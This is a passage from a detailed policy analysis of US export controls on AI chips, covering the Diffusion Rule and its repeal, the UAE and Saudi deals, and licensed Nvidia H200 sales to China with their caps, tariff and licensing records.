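Buyers could get chips outside the allocation in several ways. One was through small orders, which allowed any buyer outside the embargoed group to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the owner and report larger shipments to BIS. The limit applied to each buyer separately, so thirty companies buying the maximum would match their country's three-year allocation in one year.

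A much bigger exception covered trusted data-centre operators, which BIS called validated end users. A company from the middle group could apply for this status country by country if it accepted security conditions and a review by several departments. BIS would then let it install a quantity of chips that grew every quarter and did not count against the country's allocation.

| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
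|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave full security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Trusted operator, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Trusted operator, per company per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

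One trusted company could therefore have installed more than six times as much computing power by 2027 as the ordinary allocation for its whole country. Critics who described the rule as a cap of 50,000 chips per country omitted this. BIS had set the country allocation low partly to encourage operators to accept the security conditions. Even trusted operators would have stayed behind the leading developers, though, because BIS limited them to about the cluster size those developers would have needed twelve months earlier.

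Companies from the United States and the partner countries could apply for a broader status that let them build almost anywhere. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of the countries outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have installed up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in the UAE.

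### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on a trained model. Training produces a model's weights, and a thief who copies them gets the model's abilities without needing the thousands of chips used to train it. BIS required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published them) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and would normally refuse licences for countries outside the partner group. American and partner-country companies could still keep weights in their own data centres in middle-group countries if they met security conditions, and their customers there could still use the models over the internet.

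BIS extended this control to models trained abroad on chips covered by US rules. A French laboratory that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a company in Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model.

BIS exempted published model weights because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved, even if the better open models came from Chinese companies.

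### The case for limiting allies

BIS argued that where companies trained frontier models would affect American security for a long time. Leading developers planned clusters many times larger than any that then existed. Every large cluster or set of model weights outside the United States added some risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country. BIS wanted the planned clusters in countries where that risk was comparatively low.

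The Biden administration also worried that the AI industry would move abroad. A frontier cluster needs a great deal of electricity and money. Gulf states can supply both quickly, while new power lines in the United States are often slow to win approval. If Nvidia could sell to the Gulf without limit, developers might move their largest training runs there. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, compared the danger to the earlier loss of chip and battery manufacturing, which the government was spending heavily to bring back.

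This is an argument about lock-in, though it concerns where chips are housed more than it concerns rivals. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, but the buildings, power stations and cables around them last for decades and attract the next generation of chips. The argument is strongest for the very largest sites and is a much weaker reason for a cap on Portugal.

Research on the location of AI chips suggests that most countries would not have come close to the limit. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford surveyed the largest cloud providers' data centres and found accelerators for rent in only about thirty countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than nine-tenths of the AI data centres that rented capacity to outside customers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the research group Epoch AI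 found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its list of large AI systems, China about 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent. Both counts are incomplete, since the Oxford survey left out private clusters and Epoch AI thought its list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total.

Even so, these figures suggest that the caps mattered immediately only to a few governments with very large plans, such as those in the Gulf. In most of the middle group, the share limits imposed on Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably have mattered more, because American companies owned so much of the rentable capacity.

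### What the critics said

Governments in the middle group objected to both their placement and the caps on chips. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, argued that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits and that these countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule was especially awkward for the EU because it divided a single market. A German start-up could have bought as many chips as it could afford, while a Czech competitor would have been subject to a national cap.

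Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. That shift depends on Chinese companies having good chips to spare, and in 2025 they could not make enough for their own market. Smith's point holds even if there is no substitute today, because a government choosing a supplier for the next fifteen years will care how reliable that supplier seems.

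Several prominent American technology companies criticised the rule, while other AI companies publicly supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Commercial interest could explain the support as easily as the opposition. A cap on exports reduces chip sellers' revenue, but it benefits a laboratory that trains models in the United States if it leaves foreign competitors with less computing power.

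### Eighteen months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) summarises the department's three reasons: the burden on industry, the harm to relations with countries given second-tier status, and the damage to American innovation.

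The announcement was only a press release, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations and, on paper, exporting an H100 to Portugal still required a licence. In practice BIS enforced the worldwide requirement only for countries on some of its older lists, and for companies headquartered in China and other embargoed places. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) put the number of countries that still needed licences at about 40. These included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which BIS had listed because of concerns about missile technology, but not Poland or Portugal.

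Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the department could do this by press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action that Congress could review. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, and BIS had not submitted it.

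In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft of the promised replacement, which would again have tied licence conditions to the number of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell chip. Buyers of larger quantities would have had to disclose how they used the chips and accept inspections by US officials. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed an agreement between governments and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft within weeks. An official called it preliminary, but it shows that some people in the administration still wanted limits based on quantity, even though the administration had rejected the Diffusion Rule.

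BIS finally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented computing power and added licence requirements for five more countries. BIS removed the worldwide licence, the small-order exception and the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explained. It also abolished the trusted-operator scheme for data centres, which it had created in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule.

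### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had money and electricity and wanted far more chips than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed under ordinary licences. President Trump visited both in May 2025, in the week his administration dropped the rule. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. If all of them were B200s, one year's supply would have had about 23 times the rated computing power that the rule ordinarily allocated to the country for three years.

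The licences that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. Even at the lower rating of a B200, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, which exceeds the old country cap. But if G42 had won trusted status under the Biden rule, it could have installed a similar amount by the middle of 2026. The two policies differed mainly in their conditions and in what might come later.

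According to Tom's Hardware, the licences to supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on infrastructure in those countries. The Diffusion Rule had required security measures and promises about end users, but no matching investment. Matching roughly doubles the money a buyer must find, which limits how many buyers can use this route. It may hardly affect sovereign wealth funds that were already looking for American investments, but it would be prohibitive for most other buyers.

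In July 2026 the UAE got something better than individual licences. BIS set out the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It kept the licence requirement for the country as a whole but exempted a list of approved recipients, with no numerical cap on what they could buy:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
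- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by that date, presumably by changing their ownership or headquarters, or apply again to stay on the list. Other companies can ask to join it. The commerce secretary must then decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati company. The end-use and end-user restrictions elsewhere in the regulations still apply to everyone on the list.

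BIS justified this treatment by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its improved export controls, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion. The exemption for the armed forces is striking because BIS's 2022 case for controls centered on the military uses of these chips. BIS evidently objects to only some militaries having them, which is a reasonable position but requires it to predict which countries will be friendly in the future.

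Saudi Arabia did not get an exemption of this kind, so Humain and other Saudi buyers still need licences.

### Selling a whole system

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, the administration's offer to other countries. His order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, called for worldwide adoption of American AI technology and standards to secure the country's "continued technological dominance". It also aimed to reduce international dependence on AI from America's adversaries (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes lock-in by dependence official policy, though it doesn't use the phrase.

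The program opened in October 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Groups of companies can propose packages with five parts: chips with their data-centre and cloud equipment, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government promotes the packages it selects and can help finance them. The Commerce Department planned to offer allies a "menu" of these packages, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*. Selected packages still need an export licence if US rules require one for the buyer's country.

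The program started slowly. The department accepted proposals only from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and aimed to decide on each within 60 days of finding it complete (Federal Register, 2026). On that schedule, the last decisions were due in about September, more than a year after the president's order. Data centres take even longer to build, so the program cannot yet have tied many countries to American technology.

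A package could be harder to leave than a shipment of chips because a customer would have more to replace. A health ministry that builds its records around an American model, on an American cloud running on Nvidia chips, would face separate switching costs for each. But customers can often choose or replace one part without the others. A data centre with Nvidia chips can run an open Chinese model, and an application that reaches its model over the internet can sometimes switch models in days. Chips may be the hardest part to replace because they are expensive and data centres are designed around them.

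### A quota or a deal

The Diffusion Rule's quota set in advance how many chips each country in the middle group could buy over three years. Portugal and Saudi Arabia faced the same requirements, and operators could get more chips by improving security. This would have suited a policy of denial, since officials could limit the total and keep most frontier clusters in the United States. But it had an obvious flaw as a way to keep customers, because countries would know when their supply would run out and could look for another supplier before then.

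A deal can offer a big customer much more than a general rule can, and ask for more in return. The UAE gets chips without a numerical cap, and Washington gets investment, some control over who uses the chips, and a deadline for G42 that it can extend or let pass. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested in 2025 that new restrictions might serve as leverage in trade negotiations. The United States has the most leverage before the chips arrive. Afterwards it can withhold replacements and support, but the installed chips will keep working for years.

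The dependence is also mutual, because the UAE controls the land and the electricity. If OpenAI and Microsoft train or run important models in Abu Dhabi, a future administration that wants to cut off the UAE would have to cut off American companies too. The Diffusion Rule was meant to prevent a similar risk, and its 7 per cent limit would have kept each company's exposure small.

Deals favour countries that have something to trade, such as a sovereign wealth fund or a military partnership. A country without these may wait a long time for BIS's attention if it is on the licence list. A quota would at least entitle it to some chips, though the Diffusion Rule's quotas lasted only four months before BIS suspended them in a press release.

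The deal probably creates a stronger tie with the UAE than the quota would have, given the scale of construction and the number of American companies involved. Most countries in the former middle group have been able to buy American chips without a quota or a deal since May 2025. They use Nvidia chips because those are the best they can get, and Washington has asked for almost nothing in exchange. It is unknown whether they would keep buying them if Chinese chips became cheap and plentiful, since no country has yet had that choice.

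## The H200: licensed sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. In a social media post reproduced by ArcaMax, he wrote that, in return, 25% would "be paid to the United States of America". The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20.

Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian site ServerNews in *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia delivered about 100,000 before announcing on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped deliveries. Each sale needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and the Chinese government was stricter.

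### Two limits and the chips inside them

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | yes |
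| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no |

The MI325X only just fits within the rule's limits. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives it a TPP of 20,800, based on a rounded speed, while AMD's more exact figure of 1,307 trillion operations a second gives about 20,900. The H200 reaches only three-quarters of each limit. BIS names both chips as examples, and Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) says the rule looks tailored to them.

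BIS had learned from the A800 and the H20. In 2022 a chip escaped control by being slow on one of two measures, but now it must be under both limits to have any chance of a licence. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design another chip especially for China. Half of a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000, comfortably under the limit, but it would not qualify because no American customer had bought such a chip.

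The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips travel directly from Taiwan, if one Chinese company wants to pass them to another, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data centre abroad. BIS did not explain why Alibaba, for example, could get a licence for H200s in Hangzhou but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia, where American officials would find them easier to inspect.

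### What the seller has to certify

An application must include nine certifications or a promise to provide them before export. Without either, the presumption of denial applies again. The law firm Covington (2026) reviewed each certification, and the demanding ones concern supply.

The seller has to show that its exports will not delay any American customer's order. This applies to all of the seller's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell order counts as much as a late H200 order. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so a customer who waits as long as usual presumably has not been delayed. Without that allowance, no company with a waiting list could meet the condition.

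The seller must also certify that producing chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Chips already in stock easily meet this condition. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to fill its first orders, for 40,000 to 80,000 chips, from stock. Nvidia also told Chinese clients that it would add production capacity and open orders for it in the second quarter of 2026. That plan is harder to reconcile with the condition, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes. Nvidia maintained that licensed sales to China would not affect its American customers.

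John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that a worldwide shortage of memory chips could make the conditions hard to meet, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026).

The chips also must not be for military, intelligence or weapons work, and no party to the sale may be on the Entity List. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list, so a company on that list can still qualify. The buyer must explain how it screens its customers, describe its physical security, and name any remote users from China or seven other countries.

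Buyers that rent out computing power must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and regularly publishes open models, from publishing any that it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS says it will check certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but its inspectors cannot enter a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation. In practice, BIS would probably punish a broken promise by refusing the next licence.

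Finally, an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence allows. Nvidia seems unlikely to ship a better chip labelled as an H200, but the test also helps the government by bringing chips made in Taiwan onto American soil.

### Half of what Americans bought

The rule also limits the seller's exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 per cent of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in total TPP since the chip's launch.

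Suppose American customers had received 1.2 million H200s by the date of an application. The calculation would be:

1,200,000 × 15,800 ≈ 19 billion TPP

50 per cent of 19 billion = 9.5 billion TPP

9.5 billion ÷ 15,800 ≈ 600,000 chips

Since the rule compares each chip only with itself, the TPP cancels out and the cap is simply half the number of chips.

The cap can't shrink, because past US sales keep counting towards it, but it grows only when American customers buy more H200s. By 2026 most of them wanted Blackwell. If they bought another 20,000 H200s in a year, China's allowance would rise by 10,000, even if they also bought several million newer chips. The limit therefore depends on American demand for an ageing chip, not on how much computing power China has or what it could do with more. Each eligible chip has its own cap, so AMD's sales to China come on top of Nvidia's.

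By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips, according to Mark (2026), *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*. If each total respected the cap, American customers must have received at least 1.16 million H200s and 600,000 MI325Xs. The H200 figure is plausible, but the MI325X figure seems very high for AMD, whose accelerators sell far less than Nvidia's. AMD reports its shipments to BIS but does not publish them. BIS may also have tested each application separately, in which case the combined approvals could exceed the cap even if no single approval did.

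### The 25 per cent tariff

The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a very narrow class of imported chips. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Pillsbury gives the two bands that the tariff covers:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
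- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second. The H100 falls in neither because its memory is too slow, so a seller with spare H100s could in principle apply to export them to China and pay no tariff.

The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, factories and government, so the duty falls almost entirely on chips bound for China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, Nvidia ships it to the United States for inspection, customs collects the duty, and the chip then crosses the Pacific again to China. BIS would presume denial for a direct shipment, so the seller has little choice but to use this route.

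Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, through a procedure called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Pillsbury pointed to a possible gap, since customs law lets companies import goods temporarily for testing without paying duty. If that applied to H200s, the government would collect nothing. Nvidia evidently wasn't relying on this exemption, since in February it described its first licence as subject to American inspection and a 25 per cent duty, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

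ServerNews reported that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip. The duty on a chip declared at that value would be $6,750. The detour through the United States also gave Chinese officials another reason to be suspicious, since they reportedly feared that someone might tamper with the chips there.

### Is it a tax on exports?

The reason for this awkward arrangement is probably legal. The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) to strike down a harbour charge on exported cargo. The government had called the charge a fee for using ports, but it was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much port service a ship needs. A payment of 25 per cent of a chip's price has the same defect, because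 the cost of licensing or testing an H200 does not rise with its price.

The payment also faces a statutory objection, because the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Calling the payment a condition of the licence instead of a tax might weaken the constitutional objection, but it would conflict with this provision. Both objections apply to the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue that Trump negotiated in August 2025, since those sales involved no import on which to levy a tariff.

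The tariff falls outside the wording of both because Congress may tax imports, the chips enter the country, and customs collects the money whether or not BIS grants a licence. The Supreme Court has also read Section 232 broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), it let the president use the section to charge for licences to import oil.

A challenger could argue in court that the tariff falls almost entirely on exports, because Washington requires the chips to enter the country, exempts nearly all of those that stay, and keeps the duty when the rest leave. The challenger could add that Section 232 is meant for imports that endanger national security, and it is hard to see what danger an H200 poses by entering the country for a test that another rule requires. The argument is reasonable but weaker than the case against the 15 per cent share, because a judge would have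 to disregard the fact that the chips are actually imported. Nvidia pays the duty and is the obvious plaintiff, but it has little reason to sue the government it relies on for licences.

### Two permissions for every chip

The United States granted the first licence in February 2026, for a small number of chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had earned nothing from it and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

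By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo. Each could buy up to 75,000 H200s from Nvidia or an intermediary, but none had received any, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government.

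The House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records on 19 November. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), sellers had asked to send China 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The records listed the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped".

Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it had sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent, twice the reported limit per buyer. That figure includes Tencent's subsidiaries and may include AMD chips, which could explain why it exceeds the limit. Business Today wrote that Tencent received its full request, but J News Network cited an application by Nvidia to send it 445,000 H200s. Perhaps a smaller application replaced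 that one.

In July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

Beijing's own limits explain most of this. Covington wrote that Chinese officials reportedly told companies in January that they would allow H200 imports only in special cases such as academic research. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that by July officials were telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that each could buy limited quantities for training, with a total that might stay below 200,000. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running models because they worried about dependence on American technology.

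Reuters reported in November, in a story carried by CNA, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

### Do the numbers fit?

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would buy

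2,400,000,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 89,000 H200s

This fits the reported deliveries fairly well. If "several" companies means five, they would have received 50,000 chips, worth $1.35 billion. Nine companies would account for the whole amount. Business Today reported that sales to China in the previous quarter had been less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That is under about $1 billion, or fewer than 40,000 chips. The total for both quarters would be below the 200,000 chips that Beijing reportedly had in mind.

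The calculation is rough. Financial Express (2026) warned against treating the $2.4 billion as H200 revenue alone, because Nvidia gave one figure for all its licensed Hopper products. The $27,000 price also dates from December 2025 and varied with the size of the order. If Nvidia later charged $40,000 per chip, the same revenue would mean only 60,000 chips.

The Hong Kong stockpile fits Nvidia's reported sales much less well. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times those sales for the quarter. Nvidia could still own most of the chips and not count the revenue until delivery. But someone would then have paid about $4 billion in nonrefundable US duty on chips that no buyer had yet accepted.

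The licence figures also cast doubt on the report. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, plus those already delivered, exceed the 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved by May. If the report is right, BIS must have approved more after that, and nearly all of the chips must have arrived after Kessler's testimony in July.

The report could still be right. Reuters attributed the figure to two unnamed people, who may have been counting chips that Nvidia had set aside for China, wherever those chips were. The figure is close to the number of H200s that BIS had approved. It also matches Nvidia's inventory in December 2025, which was about 600,000 excluding 100,000 GH200s (a product that combines the chip with a central processor). Either similarity could be a coincidence.

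Prices show that Chinese companies still wanted the chip. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module. A complete server contains other expensive parts, but they cannot explain a fourfold difference.

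A company with 10,000 H200s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 12 days, whereas DeepSeek took 57. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still take nearly ten months at 40 per cent of peak speed. The same run would take less than six weeks on the 75,000 chips that Washington had approved for Alibaba. Beijing's limits therefore greatly affected what these companies could train.

### Nvidia stops

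Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Politics is the most likely reason for the timing. BIS issued its new rule on rented computing power on 16 November, and Nvidia set up a board committee for national security and export controls on the day of the halt.

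Stopping also cost Nvidia little revenue. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and most of the approved chips had not entered China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, made this point to TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia ended them.

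Washington did not withdraw the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three days later that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia removed Huang and reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump intervened, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance*.

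### The arguments over selling

Kessler defended the January rule by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The H200 went on sale in 2024, and by late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the US never relaxed its limits, it would eventually be restricting chips that American companies had stopped buying.

Critics can reply that the H200 should be compared with the other chips a Chinese company can get. It outperforms the Chinese alternatives and sells for several times its official price on the unofficial market. A limit that rises as the best American chips improve will keep allowing sales of chips like this as long as Chinese chipmakers are behind. Kessler's argument is strongest once they have nearly caught up, because a sale would then add little to what China already has.

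Nvidia has relied more on the argument for lock-in by dependence, which stresses the danger from competitors. It argued in December 2025 that completely blocking American exports had only helped foreign rivals, and Kress told investors in February that Chinese chipmakers could "disrupt the structure of the global AI industry over the long term".

Sales can create dependence only if Beijing lets the chips in, and it let in only small numbers. It also tried to steer them towards training, so that Chinese suppliers would provide the chips for running models. A company that trains its models on Nvidia chips and runs them on Huawei's has to make every model work on both, which gives it experience it would need to leave CUDA. Some dependence would remain, because the H200 is hardest to replace in training. But Huawei would still get customers, so Nvidia's argument justifies selling far fewer than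 the 3.4 million chips that it and AMD asked to sell.

Huang has also argued that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. He has put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year in the near future, which would be a significant sum even for Nvidia. The H200 brought in much less. In the quarter when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion, so it could clearly have paid for its research without those sales. Nvidia also has other products to sell in China. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

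David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the president's freedom to decide. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS approved chip exports to China. Sacks endorsed a social media post complaining that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". The argument has some merit, because a president who can offer or withhold chips has more leverage in trade talks. The committee nonetheless backed the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Its supporters answer that the bill keeps licensing in place and writes parts of the H200 rule into law, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) pointed out. Buyers might also find American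 supply more dependable if it were based on a statute.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs that committee and sponsored the bill, argued against the sales at a hearing on 14 January. He said Nvidia's chips are so good that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy them freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing also doubted that China was about to take the lead as things stood. If China is well behind because it lacks chips, the United States has little need to sell it any to stay ahead. The administration replies that nobody proposed unrestricted sales and that BIS approved only about a quarter of what the companies wanted. That is still enough chips for several very large training clusters.

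The records published in November show that BIS had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that these companies accounted for more than 30 per cent of the approvals, and asked whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

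Part of this criticism is unfair. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and restored it only in June, after BIS had approved their licences. But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and its 150,000 chips make up more than half of the 272,000. BIS pointed to the additional security requirements in its January rule, but these did not cover companies on the Pentagon's list, so they do not address the complaint about Tencent.

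The committee also objected to some other companies named in Nvidia's applications, because press reports had raised concerns that they might divert chips. Every application nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Mark. These ratings matter because the rule depends heavily on what the seller certifies. On 1 and 2 December lawmakers questioned Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, and said afterwards that neither man seemed to be in charge of export compliance, as Reuters reported in Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia says that it has a team for keeping its products from bad actors, that it is strengthening its safeguards, and that all its H200 shipments were legal and approved by BIS. However good its compliance team is, Nvidia would still have to rely on a Chinese cloud company's own account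 of who was using its servers.

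## Blackwell: withholding the newest chips and putting US buyers first

When President Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, he excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. Politicians often describe this as saving the best chips for Americans, a phrase that combines two policies a government could adopt separately. One is to refuse China the newest chips, and the other is to give American buyers priority for whatever Nvidia and AMD can make. If the government only refuses sales to China, a company in Seoul can buy as many Blackwells as it can pay for while an American company waits. A Chinese company could still buy Blackwells under a priority rule alone, once American customers had enough.

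At the start of December 2026, the United States was withholding the newest chips from China, and Congress was about to write that policy into law. The United States put its own buyers first only to a small extent, through the supply conditions that BIS attaches to H200 licences.

### What China is missing

Nvidia's published specifications give the following comparison. The arithmetic speeds behind the TPP figures are for dense matrices, as BIS requires.

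| | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 36,000 | about 140,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 141 | up to 192 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |
| Link speed (GB per second) | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Chips in the largest standard linked group | 8 | 72 | 72 |

A B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about two months on 50,000 H200s and would take less than four weeks on the same number of B200s.

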